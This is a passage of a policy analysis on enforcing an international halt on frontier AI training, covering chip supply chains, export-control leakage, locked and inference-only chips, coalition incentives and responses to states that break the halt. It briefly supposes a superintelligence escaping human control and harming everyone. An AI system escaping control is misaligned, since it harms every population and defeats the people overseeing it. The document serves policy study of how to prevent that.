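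Two other penalties work however much money a company has. A government can cut the company off from chips, as the US did with components for the Chinese telecoms company ZTE. In 2017 ZTE pleaded guilty to illegally shipping American equipment to Iran and paid nearly $900 million, but it then lied about disciplining the staff responsible. The US Commerce Department banned it from buying American parts in April 2018, and within weeks ZTE had shut down its main operations. The ban threatened the company much more than the fine had, but it was also easy to trade away. President Trump lifted it that July in return for another billion dollars and new management, after Xi Jinping had asked him to help.

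The other is prison. Executives would have a personal reason to find out what their subsidiaries were doing if they had to sign a declaration of all their company's computing and a false one were a crime. American courts jailed two Volkswagen employees, one for seven years, and the scandal cost the company more than €30 billion. Neither risk had stopped the fraud, presumably because the people involved didn't expect to be caught. Severe penalties are therefore unlikely to stop companies from evading the halt if the chance of detection is negligible.

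### When a government looks away

A government may find out about a breach and decide not to act. The New Republic notes that AI stocks accounted for nearly three quarters of the gains in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, in the year to October. Prosecuting a leading laboratory could therefore cost millions of voters part of their savings. The government's army might also want the forbidden model. If the government knowingly lets the work continue, the company's breach becomes covert defection by the state.

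Regulators often go easy on important firms at home. The European Parliament investigated the diesel scandal and found in 2017 that member states had neglected their duty to enforce the ban on software that cheats emissions tests, and that none had discovered Volkswagen's. Local officials can also shield companies from the national government. During China's campaign against air pollution between 2013 and 2017, authorities in Hebei and Shandong disabled monitors and under-reported emissions to protect their factories, until Beijing sent inspectors who bypassed the local authorities.

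A more encouraging case centred on the same two provinces. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, an ozone-depleting gas banned under the Montreal Protocol, were rising again. Air measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China, where manufacturers had been using the gas to make insulating foam. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions soon fell sharply. Because the breach had stopped, other countries never had to decide how much officials had known about it.

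A halt could use a similar test. The treaty would hold each government responsible for its companies' violations, whether or not it knew about them, and give it a fixed time, say 30 days, to shut an exposed site and let foreign inspectors in. Suppose the other parties initially see a 20 percent chance that the government was complicit. They expect an innocent government to meet the deadline 90 percent of the time and a complicit one 30 percent. If the government meets the deadline, the chance of complicity falls to about 8 percent. If it doesn't, the chance rises to 64 percent, and the parties would have good reason to treat the breach as the state's own.

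A complicit government could still give up one site and protect another. Inspectors should therefore also ask for the company's purchase records and interview its staff, because a government that had been deceived would also want to know where the rest of the chips were.

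## Control the supply of chips to states outside the halt

A government outside the halt has no duty to open its purchase records or admit inspectors. But it still needs chips, and only China has much prospect of making its own. The parties can withhold chips without a holdout's cooperation, so supply is one of the few things they control directly.

### From the lithography machine to the data centre

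Chips are made on wafers, thin discs of silicon on which lithography machines print circuits with light. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML in the Netherlands sells EUV machines. Each weighs 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Barry Eichengreen, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday write in Mint that delivering one takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. Machines this large are unlikely to be smuggled. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship one to China. Germany could also block production, because ASML gets its mirrors from a single German firm, Zeiss.

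Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines are harder to control because Chinese factories already have many of them. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, has used them to make 7-nanometre AI chips, which are about three years behind what EUV machines can make. By 2024 it could also produce some 5-nanometre chips. Many of SMIC's chips come out faulty, according to *building the pause button*, a guide to the supply chain by the campaign group PauseAI. To hold SMIC back, the Netherlands and Japan (home of Nikon, the other main supplier) would have to withhold spare parts and repairs as well as new machines.

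The American think tank NIPP (2024) counted only three companies with factories able to make modern AI processors: TSMC, Samsung and Intel. Including TSMC in a treaty would be awkward because it is based in Taiwan, which China claims and most governments don't recognise as a state. The parties might have to make TSMC comply through the American and Dutch suppliers of its equipment.

A finished processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. TSMC does most of the advanced packaging that joins the memory to the processor. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips took about 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging capacity and HBM but only about 12 percent of its advanced processor production, according to *Measured from the feed*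 (2026). Memory and packaging are therefore better places to cut supply than processor production, since closing HBM lines would hurt few industries besides AI, while closing the most advanced processor lines would also disrupt the production of phones and laptops.

| Step | Main suppliers | Governments that must join | China's substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML, Zeiss | Netherlands, Germany | A reported prototype |
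| DUV lithography | ASML, Nikon | Netherlands, Japan | Its own machines, with some foreign parts |
| Processor manufacture | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | Taiwan, South Korea, United States | SMIC, a few years behind |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | Domestic firms trying to catch up |
| Advanced packaging | Mainly TSMC | Taiwan | A large but less advanced industry |

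Fithian told Nautilus that China has come closer than any other country to building the whole chain at home but still isn't very close. A laboratory in Shenzhen had reportedly built a prototype EUV machine by early 2025, but it hadn't yet made working chips. According to Yudkowsky and Soares's website, copying the full chain would take even a technologically advanced country more than a decade. An embargo might shorten that, because it would send Nvidia's remaining Chinese customers to Huawei. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes China's protected home market as a structural advantage, because steady demand pays for research and larger factories.

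China could also retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, which are used in chipmaking equipment and which it refines most of the world's supply of. Parties that had stopped making training chips would be hurt less than they would be today, but their carmakers and arms manufacturers would still suffer.

An embargo on any other holdout would need China's help, since a Gulf state that couldn't buy from Nvidia could turn to Huawei. If Washington and Beijing both joined, a holdout without chip factories would have nowhere to buy new AI chips in quantity. *The Closing Window* (2026) raises the speculative possibility of making chips without a giant factory, which would end this control over supply.

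### How well have export controls held?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, or about 3 percent of the world's AI compute. That much smuggling is tolerable if the goal is to keep China behind, but it is 33 times the largest pool that a two-year halt can leave outside, which is 20,000 H100-equivalents.

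Prosecutors have caught only part of this trade. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At roughly $31,000 per chip, that is about 5,000 chips, less than 1 percent of the central estimate.

The same week, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s to approved Chinese customers for a quarter of the revenue. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100 and has more memory, so a single licensed order of 20,000 would fill the largest pool that the halt could tolerate. H200s use the same scarce manufacturing capacity as newer chips, as the think tank CNAS (2026) points out, so they are not surplus goods. Contrary Research's *drawing geopolitical boundaries* traces seven years of American controls that changed as officials' views of AI and China changed.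 A treaty embargo would have to take away any single president's discretion to change the controls.

Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, so customs officers have nothing to intercept. ChinaTalk estimates a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Subtracting Epoch AI's figures for Chinese-owned and smuggled chips leaves about a million, so renting may have given China more compute than smuggling did. This estimate is rough because the two sources count differently and ChinaTalk's total is very uncertain. Washington's November restrictions cover rented chips, but American rules can't easily reach a cloud provider that has already bought its hardware and has no other American ties.

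A stricter embargo would therefore have to do far better than the present one. At Epoch AI's growth rate, the world would add about 32 million H100-equivalents in 2026. If the parties kept producing at that pace and all the leaked chips went to one holdout, a leak of one chip in 1,600 would put it over the limit within a year. Historically, about one in 30 has leaked. Better customs work might close some of that gap, but stopping production would close it completely because there would be no new chips to smuggle. It would also give the parties more time to respond to each other's cheating, as Gan's model implies.

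### Chips that stop without permission

If production continues, the parties can build the control into the chip. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes "offline licensing", in which each chip counts its own operations and shuts down, or slows drastically, once it has used up a fixed budget. The owner then needs a new licence, which can arrive on a memory stick, so the method works even in a data centre with no internet connection. A regulator could refuse to renew the licence of any chip that had moved to a prohibited country. Intel already sells server processors with features it can switch on after the sale.

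Each chip's budget has to be much shorter than the time the forbidden run would take. A state with as much computing power as China's companies, 1.12 million H100-equivalents, could do a run of 5×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 13 days. With a month's budget on every chip, it could finish the run twice after the regulator cut it off, and with a week's budget it would get just over halfway. To keep the same state below the MIRI draft's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, each licence would have to expire after 37 minutes, which is hardly practical.

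Security is the harder problem. Al Ramiah and colleagues think engineers could add licensing to existing chips within a year by updating their firmware, the built-in software that operates a chip, but they rate this method's resistance to tampering as low. A government could rewrite the firmware or forge licences. A sealed enclosure with its own supervising processor would be much harder to tamper with, but it needs several years of research.

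Unlike these licences, Buterin's weekly signatures would unlock every machine at once. The signing bodies therefore couldn't exempt a favoured holdout's locked machines from a halt, but they also couldn't shut down only a holdout's machines, whereas a regulator issuing individual licences could. Buterin suggests that the bodies might have to prove that they had published the signatures on a blockchain, a public record that anyone, including a holdout, could read.

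The button could also backfire while some hardware lacks the lock. Suppose every large machine in the world had the lock except one holdout's 1.12 million H100-equivalents. If the signing bodies pressed the button, that holdout's share of the world's running industrial AI compute would rise from 5.5 percent to 100 percent. Buterin calls the button a temporary stopgap, because what takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later.

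### The hardwired pause

In October 2026 a team of 26 researchers, including Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, proposed a "hardwired pause", in which factories would stop making chips capable of training and instead make "inference-only" chips, which can run approved models but are of no practical use for training new ones. The parties would retire the old chips as the new ones arrived. Holliday suggests a pause of about ten years. He and his co-authors write in Mint that it could last longer, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

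Such chips already exist on a small scale. The HC1, from the Toronto company Taalas, has a small Meta model with 8 billion weights permanently etched into its transistors. Taalas claims the chip produces about 17,000 tokens (fragments of words) per second for each user, 74 times as many as an H200, though nobody had published an independent test when AI Central's *Hardwired* described it. The American chipmaker AMD bought Taalas in August, according to a report that *Hardwired Distributed Processing Units for Inference* (2026) cites. At the HC1's density, a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights, would fill about 84 chips.

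The HC1 needs neither HBM nor advanced packaging. If the same were true of all inference-only chips, the parties could close most of the world's HBM and advanced packaging lines, and inspectors could treat any new order for HBM as suspicious. That would be much simpler than checking what each chip was for.

Customers now have a good reason to avoid such a chip, because it becomes useless when a better model comes out, but a pause would largely remove that objection. *Exstill*, a design for small models, avoids the problem by fixing a model's architecture, the pattern of its calculations, while letting the owner load new weights. *Exstill* (2026) presents this as a commercial advantage, but under a pause it would be a loophole. If nine-tenths of a reinforcement-learning run consisted of the model's attempts at tasks, which are ordinary inference, a developer could run those attempts on legal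 chips and reload the weights after each update. A hidden pool of 20,000 training chips could then do the work of 200,000, finishing in ten weeks a run that would otherwise take two years.

A chip with loadable weights would have to check for a regulator's signature and reject weights without one, which brings back the risk of forgery. Etched weights are safer, but some risk remains. The HC1 has some ordinary memory for adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust how the model behaves, and a chip allowed under the halt would need limits on adapters too. Even a model that no one could alter could help people design better algorithms.

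Krueger (2026) writes in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* that governments could locate and govern more than 99.9 percent of existing chips. At the end of 2025, the remaining 0.1 percent would have been about 20,000 H100-equivalents, right at the limit for a two-year halt. If the stock had grown to 52 million H100-equivalents by the time of the census, 0.1 percent of it could finish the 5×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run in about nine months. The AI Futures Project's figure of 98.5 percent would leave 15 times as many chips missing.

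Fithian argues that such a complete census is possible because expensive equipment leaves records. A business that spends $10 million on computers will report them to the tax authorities to claim the deduction. This is convincing for American companies but much less so for a defence ministry, which pays no tax, or for buyers of smuggled chips, who have already falsified the paperwork.

Fithian also argues that cheating would take too many chips to hide. He estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its leading model, on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months. If each chip were only as fast as an H100, the training run would have used roughly 5×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and the real total was probably higher because the site has newer chips. He adds that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. That is plausible if he means chips that Chinese companies own, but less so if he includes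 smuggled and rented chips.

The plan's cost is harder to judge. Krueger says it wouldn't wreck the American economy. At 2025 prices for H100s, the stock of AI chips at the end of that year would cost about $630 billion, which is a rough ceiling on the value of the hardware owners would have to give up. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that owners normally expect AI chips to lose value quickly as faster ones replace them. During a pause, no faster training chips would be on sale, so the old ones would stay useful for longer and scrapping them would be a bigger loss. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday warn that the developers of approved models could become protected monopolists unless governments regulated them.

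The plan's designers acknowledge that it leaves a large gap in dealing with holdouts. Holliday told Nautilus that the team studied only the case in which the United States and China both want a pause, provided each can verify that the other is pausing. Fithian said a superpower that openly refused could "at least be slowed down a lot", but that imposing a pause on it would be much more difficult.

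### A holdout that already has its chips

Both designs work on chips that leave the factory after the rules change. To retrofit older chips, technicians would have to update the firmware or open each server and attach a secure device. An unwilling state would not let them in, but in a willing state the work would not take much labour. China's 1.12 million H100-equivalents would fill about 140,000 standard servers, and at two hours each, 200 technicians could convert them in about nine months once a reliable device existed.

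A large stock of chips would last a holdout for decades, even if 9 percent wore out each year. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, faulty processors and memory interrupted the run 220 times in 54 days. If every interruption had destroyed a chip, about 9 percent of the chips would have failed in a year. That rate is probably too high, since some faults go away after a restart. The next table assumes that the holdout can't replace its losses and also shows a much faster loss of 30 percent a year.

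| Holdout's stock (H100-equivalents) | Time for a 5×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run today | Years until 20,000 remain, losing 9% a year | Years, losing 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 145 days | 17 | 4.5 |
| 1.12 million | 13 days | 43 | 11 |
| 2.8 million | 5 days | 52 | 14 |

Obsolescence doesn't constrain a holdout much either. An old chip runs as fast as it did when new. It becomes less useful commercially because competitors have better chips, but if the rest of the world has stopped, the holdout has no faster competitors.

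An embargo can still keep a large stock of chips from growing. If a holdout started with 1.12 million H100-equivalents and its stock grew at the world's recent rate, it would have about 7.6 million after two years. Under a perfect embargo, and with no chip factories of its own, it would have just over 900,000. That difference matters if a dangerous model needs many experiments or a run much larger than 5×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. But China would need to make only about 100,000 H100-equivalents a year to replace annual losses of 9 percent, and its factories can probably do that already.

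A large stock of chips is easiest to disable if its owner once accepted locked chips, which stop working when their licences expire. A state that joined the halt, replaced its hardware with locked chips and later left would lose most of its compute. Governments would anticipate this, and one that doubted the halt would want to take the new chips and keep the old ones running. The parties could prevent that by supplying a locked chip only in exchange for an unlocked one of equal capacity, which inspectors would then destroy.

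## Give outside states reasons to join

Exchanging old chips for new ones appeals only to a state that wants to be in the halt. Most governments have few AI chips and no plan to build superintelligence, but many would still have good reasons to stay out.

### Why staying out can pay

If a halt prevents a catastrophe, it protects every country, including those that never signed. A non-party gets that safety without admitting inspectors, declaring its chips or paying to police others, which economists call free-riding.

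Staying out can also be profitable, because companies that still want to train models will look for a country where it is legal. At $2 per chip-hour, a site with 20,000 H100-equivalents would earn about $350 million a year, and the price would probably rise once the halt made most of the world's chips unavailable for training.

Third countries already sell compute in much this way. Alibaba rented it from Megaspeed, a Singapore company, according to Mint's *US officials keen to squeeze China's AI dreams should exercise caution*. Before Washington's November restrictions, the Institute for Progress had forecast that nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from rented data centres abroad by the end of 2027, Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* reports. The new rule requires licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,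 Thailand and Brazil, according to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*. All five countries can host serious contenders to build superintelligence, even though none is a serious contender itself.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team, the group behind the draft treaty, concedes in an essay that even harmless outsiders weaken a halt, because the parties have to watch them. Each party pays the most at the beginning, when there are many outsiders and few parties to share the cost. If watching one outsider costs 1 unit a year, four parties watching six outsiders pay 1.5 units each, while eight parties watching two pay 0.25. The team expects small countries, which have little intelligence capacity of their own, to be the most reluctant.

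Besides offshore research and emigrating researchers, it lists a commercial harm. Companies outside the halt could undercut those inside, which would then lobby their governments to stay out. This reluctance could spread between countries.

### Why large coalitions unravel

The economist Scott Barrett has studied this problem since the 1990s, mainly in environmental treaties. Because no world government can make states keep their promises, he looks for self-enforcing treaties, in which no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

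Suppose there are ten identical states. Each state that halts loses 35 points but gives every state, including itself, 10 points of safety. Each state ends up with 65 points if all ten halt and 0 if none do.

The full halt doesn't last, because a state that leaves gives up 10 points of safety but saves 35, so it rises from 65 to 90. The next state has the same incentive, and departures stop only when four members remain. Those four get 5 points each, and the six outsiders get 40 each. If another member left, the remaining three would be 5 points worse off than with no halt at all, so they would leave too. The first to leave would then get 0 instead of 5, so all four stay. With four members, the ten states get 260 points in total, compared with 650 under a full halt.

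Barrett concludes that treaties of this kind attract many members mainly when there is little to gain. If the loss from halting rises to 85 points, the stable coalition grows to nine, but its members still get only 5 points each, and even a full halt would give them only 15.

The example treats every state's halt as equally useful, which fits small states better than large ones. A state with a million H100-equivalents could defeat the halt alone. Safety then depends on what Barrett calls the weakest link. Smallpox eradication did too, because any country that still had the disease could reinfect the others. If one departure removed all the benefit, a state that left the group of ten would lose 100 points to save 35, so it would stay. The largest chip owners therefore have less reason to free-ride. They are tempted instead by what they could gain from racing alone, which this example leaves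 out.

### Entry conditions and trade measures

Under a minimum-participation clause, a treaty takes effect only once enough states have ratified it. If the ten states require all ten to ratify, each one chooses between 65 points and 0, and all of them join. If they require only seven, the seven members get 35 points each and the three outsiders get 70, so every state will try to be one of the three.

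The clause is less useful after the halt has begun. If one of the ten states withdraws, the other nine get 55 points each by carrying on and 0 by giving up. They would rather carry on, and a state thinking of leaving knows this.

It also matters whether the entry-into-force clause names particular states or sets a minimum share of world compute. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests names 44 states that must ratify it, which gives each of them a veto, and it has never entered into force. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, required ratification by at least eleven states that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controls. A two-thirds rule for compute would be too weak, because the United States alone has 72 percent of the world's compute by Epoch AI's estimate. A 90 percent rule would require the United States, China and several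 other states to ratify, without giving any small state a veto.

Trade measures keep up the pressure after the treaty takes effect. In the next table, each member's restrictions cost each outsider 5 points.

| Other states in the halt | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out | Staying out, with trade measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 6 | 35 | 60 | 30 |
| 9 | 65 | 90 | 45 |

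With five others in the halt, a state is indifferent between joining and staying out. With six, it prefers to join, and each new member makes joining more attractive to the rest. The ten states could therefore combine a clause requiring seven members, which would get the halt past this tipping point, with the trade measures, which would then bring in the other three. Once all ten had joined, the restrictions would cost nothing because there would be no state left to impose them on.

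Members could also pay outsiders to join. A fifth state loses 25 points by joining the stable four, but its joining gives the four a combined 40 points of extra safety, so they could compensate it and still gain. However, each of the four would prefer the other three to pay.

### What the Montreal Protocol offered

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted CFCs, gases then common in refrigerators. It combined an entry condition, trade measures and payments. Parties had to stop importing CFCs from non-parties. Later, they also had to stop exporting CFCs to non-parties and buying refrigerators containing CFCs from them. South Korea, which exported such goods, joined in 1992.

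Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply, and richer parties set up a fund in 1990 to pay their additional costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified. The timing suggests that both the money and the trade measures helped, though it doesn't show how much each contributed.

A compute halt has some of the same advantages, because a few companies make most AI chips and customs officers can stop shipments at a border. Barrett argues that the threat to restrict trade in CFCs was credible partly because the restrictions also kept production from moving from members to non-parties. A ban on AI services from non-parties would likewise protect companies that had accepted the halt.

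But AI services and published models are hard to exclude because they arrive over the internet, and products made with forbidden AI would be harder still. The parties to the Montreal Protocol considered banning goods that were made with CFCs but no longer contained them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs, and decided in 1993 that this was impractical. Customs officers would find it even harder to tell whether a forbidden model had helped design a medicine or a car.

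The ozone problem was also much easier. The US government estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of more than $1 trillion, even if no one else acted. Chemical companies could sell substitutes. No such estimate exists for a country halting AI on its own. A country that kept making CFCs did only limited damage, whereas one that built an uncontrollable superintelligence could undo everyone else's effort.

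### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty offered

The Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* raises the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as a possible model for AI. The treaty offered states help with civilian nuclear technology if they gave up nuclear weapons and accepted inspections. The five recognised nuclear powers also promised to negotiate towards disarmament. About 190 states have joined, although many complain that the five haven't kept that promise.

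A halt would be fairer in one way, since it would bind the United States and China too. But the two countries would still have most of the world's chips and the best existing models, so other governments might see the halt as another club for the powerful.

Civilian nuclear aid was a risky reward because it taught recipients skills they could use for weapons. India took the plutonium for its 1974 test from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries receiving such aid were more likely to start weapons programmes. Sending chips to new members of a halt would create a similar danger.

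The nuclear suppliers also weakened the incentive they offered. In 1992 they agreed to supply only countries that put all their nuclear facilities under inspection, but in 2008 they exempted India, which was still outside the NPT. The United States wanted India as a partner. A coalition that badly wanted a Gulf state's money or access to India's market might make a similar exemption, and other outside states would learn that they could wait for one too.

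### What a coalition could offer

The main reward proposed in the MIRI essay is access to the coalition's monitored computing for socially beneficial purposes. Sharing access avoids much of the nuclear problem because the chips stay in the coalition's data centres, where inspectors can watch them and operators can cut off a state that leaves. It might also be cheap, since a halt on training would leave many chips idle. One percent of the end-2025 stock could give 20 countries 10,000 H100-equivalents each.

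The offer works only if outsiders can't get the same thing without joining. A government whose hospitals can already buy an American AI service won't accept inspections to get it. The coalition would therefore have to reserve its computing for members or give them a much better price, and either would mean refusing paying customers.

The United States has used access to chips as leverage before. In January 2025 the Biden administration sorted countries into tiers with different access to American AI chips, but the Trump administration dropped the rule in May. Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, argued for keeping some system of tiers, treating India, Israel and Poland better, and using chips as leverage in negotiations. A halt could also have tiers, with access based on inspections rather than relations with the United States.

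Richer members would also give poorer ones technical help and pay more of the monitoring costs. According to the essay, the United States, China and other large economies would join early and do the most expensive work, so the system would already be running when other states joined. The International Atomic Energy Agency charges its members largely according to their ability to pay, and a halt could be funded the same way.

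Security guarantees would matter more to a state that fears the coalition itself. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, warn that if American AI development looks threatening enough, adversaries may take extreme action to stop it. They consider how the United States could show that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. A halt would help because it would stop the United States from building the systems that others fear most. Promises alone might persuade few governments. In 1994 Russia, Britain and the United States provided security assurances to Ukraine when it gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil, and Russia invaded Ukraine twenty years later.

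For states that still refuse, the essay proposes banning imports of their AI services and imposing wider trade sanctions and visa bans. It also relies on withholding chips and, as a last resort, disrupting dangerous projects. It calls staying outside to build superintelligence "a visible, difficult, losing bet". That may be true for a small state with few chips, but a state that only wants to free-ride isn't trying to build superintelligence, and the coalition would have to decide how severely to punish it. The essay also cites North Korea as a good example of how the world deals with such countries, an odd choice because North Korea succeeded in building nuclear weapons.

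### Rewards or punishments?

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares penalties with rewards. It uses the same kind of race as their 2019 study, in which careless developers move faster but risk disaster. The 2020 model also lets careful developers give up some of their own speed to slow a careless rival or speed up a careful one.

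In the model, when careless developers move 1.5 times as fast as careful ones and the risk of disaster is between about 33 and 78 percent, everyone would do better if all were careful, but carelessness spreads because individual developers gain from it. Above 78 percent, caution spreads without intervention. Below 33 percent, carelessness is better for everyone.

Punishment works over more of that middle range than rewards do. It can help even when the punisher loses as much speed as its rival, and a penalty strong enough to stop the rival makes caution prevail throughout the range. Rewards help only if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses. If that net gain is 1.5, equal to the careless developer's speed, the risk needed for rewarders to beat careless developers falls from 78 to 44 percent.

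Developers who give rewards also rarely last, because careful developers who accept rewards without giving any do better. A halt's members would similarly disagree over who should pay for the fund or the shared computing.

Han and colleagues nevertheless prefer rewards when nobody knows the risk, because strong punishment can suppress useful work if the danger turns out to be low. They favour punishment when the risk is known to be high. This advice is reasonable for ordinary technology but suits a halt poorly. In the model, only the careless developer suffers the disaster, whereas a superintelligence that escaped control would harm everyone, so being too lenient is more dangerous. The reward in the model is also faster development, which a halt can't offer.

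### China won't accept second place

A share of someone else's computing wouldn't tempt China much, because it already has so many chips. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026), by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, starts from the premise that China won't agree to slow down if the deal keeps it permanently in second place. Salib and Goldstein want the United States to offer a mutual deal and to be ready to restrict trade with China to encourage it to accept.

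The worked example shows why the terms of the offer matter. At a perceived danger of 0.15, a mutual race is worth 27.5 points to each government. If a halt that kept China in second place were worth only 20 points to Beijing, it would refuse unless threatened with a loss of trade worth more than 7.5 points. An equal halt is worth 40 points, so Beijing would prefer it to a race even without a threat, though it would still be tempted to cheat.

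The United States and China would have to agree on what counts as equal. If each kept the chips it has, the United States would have about seven times as much compute. A single ceiling on the size of training runs would let China catch up to it, which looks more acceptable to Beijing but would require Washington to give up its lead.

Chinese commentators' suspicion supports Salib's premise. In Global Times' *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua said of American companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." He was speaking to a state newspaper, so his remark is better evidence of the message Beijing promotes than of its negotiating position.

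The United States may be just as unwilling to accept equality. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead over China the United States needed before it could slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, and American policy implied "the larger, the better". Amodei has written that democracies should keep their lead over autocracies as large as possible. If the United States will slow down only with the largest possible lead, its terms are almost exactly the deal that Salib expects China to reject.

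ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the United States could slow down without a deal because Chinese developers learn so much from American models. If American companies held each model back for six months, the balance between the two countries might hardly change. This is a good argument for modest delays, but a long halt would still need a deal, because a halt lasting years would outlast America's lead.

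### Would a threat to trade work?

China has reason to doubt that Washington would carry out such a threat. President Trump backed down from his 2025 trade war after China retaliated, GZERO Media notes. By the end of that year, his administration was holding off on new export controls and sanctions over Chinese cyberespionage because it feared upsetting the truce, according to Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent had to push against more cautious advisers for months to get even the November rule, the Los Angeles Times reports in *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026).

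Beijing responded to that rule with restraint. It warned of countermeasures, but it also extended its suspension of export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony, according to Hindustan Times. A researcher at China's commerce ministry said China was being patient and had "many options". America's need for those minerals limits how long it could keep up a trade fight. Asia Society, an American policy organisation, expects duplicating even part of the supply chains for critical minerals and rare earths to cost the US government hundreds of billions of dollars and take many years.

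A more serious objection is that the threat could weaken over time. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* says that American export controls "turbocharged" China's drive for technological self-reliance. Suppose China would lose 30 points if it were cut off from American trade and technology today, and its growing self-sufficiency reduces that loss by a fifth each year. The loss would stay above the 7.5 points needed in the earlier example for about six years. If the threat made China speed up, so that the loss shrank by two-fifths each year, it would stay above 7.5 points for less than three years.

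Nobody knows how much of China's effort the controls caused. China's strategy of making chips at home long predates American restrictions on AI chips, according to another Carnegie Endowment article (2025). When Washington began licensing H200 sales, China approved only some imports, with conditions meant to protect that strategy, according to Brookings. So relaxing the controls wouldn't necessarily make China depend on American chips again. China is also still far behind. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* reports that Huawei would make about 750,000 of its newest AI chips in a year, which would provide less than 1 percent of the computing capacity its American competitors produce. The threat will probably stay effective for several years, which is a reason to make it only when there is a definite agreement for China to accept.

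Even then, China might sign and cheat. The Council on Foreign Relations says that China has a poor record of keeping arms-control commitments and that Chinese military strategists see arms control as a way for great powers to protect their advantages. That record is a reason to insist on inspections. There is also reason to offer equal terms, because a halt that preserved America's lead would confirm what those strategists already believe.

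The current controls don't do what Salib wants, because Washington hasn't offered to lift them if China joins a halt. They apply whether China races or stops, so they give it no reason to stop. To make the controls useful in a negotiation, Washington would have to say which restrictions it would lift and what inspectors would have to confirm first. It would also have to want a halt, which Trump's Shenzhen speech makes doubtful.

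The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggests that the two governments start by defining urgent safety concerns and sharing some AI research. Those steps are easier to accept than a halt and don't require a threat, but they don't change either side's incentive to race. If the talks ever produced an actual limit, China could add its own trade threat by warning that it would restrict mineral exports if the United States signed and then backed out.

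## Respond when a state openly breaks the halt

Rewards and trade threats won't restrain every government. If a party expels its inspectors and announces that it is restarting large training runs, the other parties have to stop it before breakout. A state with 100,000 H100-equivalents could finish a run of 5×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about 145 days, and one with China's 1.12 million could finish it in 13. The experiments that come before such a run would probably add months, but the other parties can't count on that delay because the defector may have already done the experiments in secret.

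### Confirm the breach and demand a stop

Under Article XI of the MIRI draft, a party that suspects a breach notifies the accused government, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain itself. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the complaining party can ask the Executive Council for a challenge inspection, and the accused government must open the site within 24 hours of the council's call. The process takes about six days, plus the council's deliberations. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for the explanation alone. Scher and colleagues chose shorter deadlines, hoping that frightened parties would wait for a ruling before acting on their own.

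Six days is still nearly half of China's 13 days. The parties could therefore demand at the outset that the defector cut power to its largest sites while the talks continue. The defector could do that in an afternoon and restore power if the accusation proved wrong.

A demand carries almost no risk of war, and it can work on a government that is bluffing or bargaining. In March 1993 North Korea gave notice that it would leave the NPT. After talks with the United States, it suspended its withdrawal one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect, and a 1994 deal froze its plutonium production until 2002.

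### Impose sanctions

If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, order the state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions" under Article XII. That article makes force a last resort. Except in emergencies, parties must first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

Sanctions have usually worked too slowly to stop a project that could finish in months. North Korea expelled its inspectors in December 2002 and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea claimed it had already served all but one day of that in 1993. After it tested a bomb in October 2006, the Security Council imposed sanctions through Resolution 1718, but North Korea went on building weapons.

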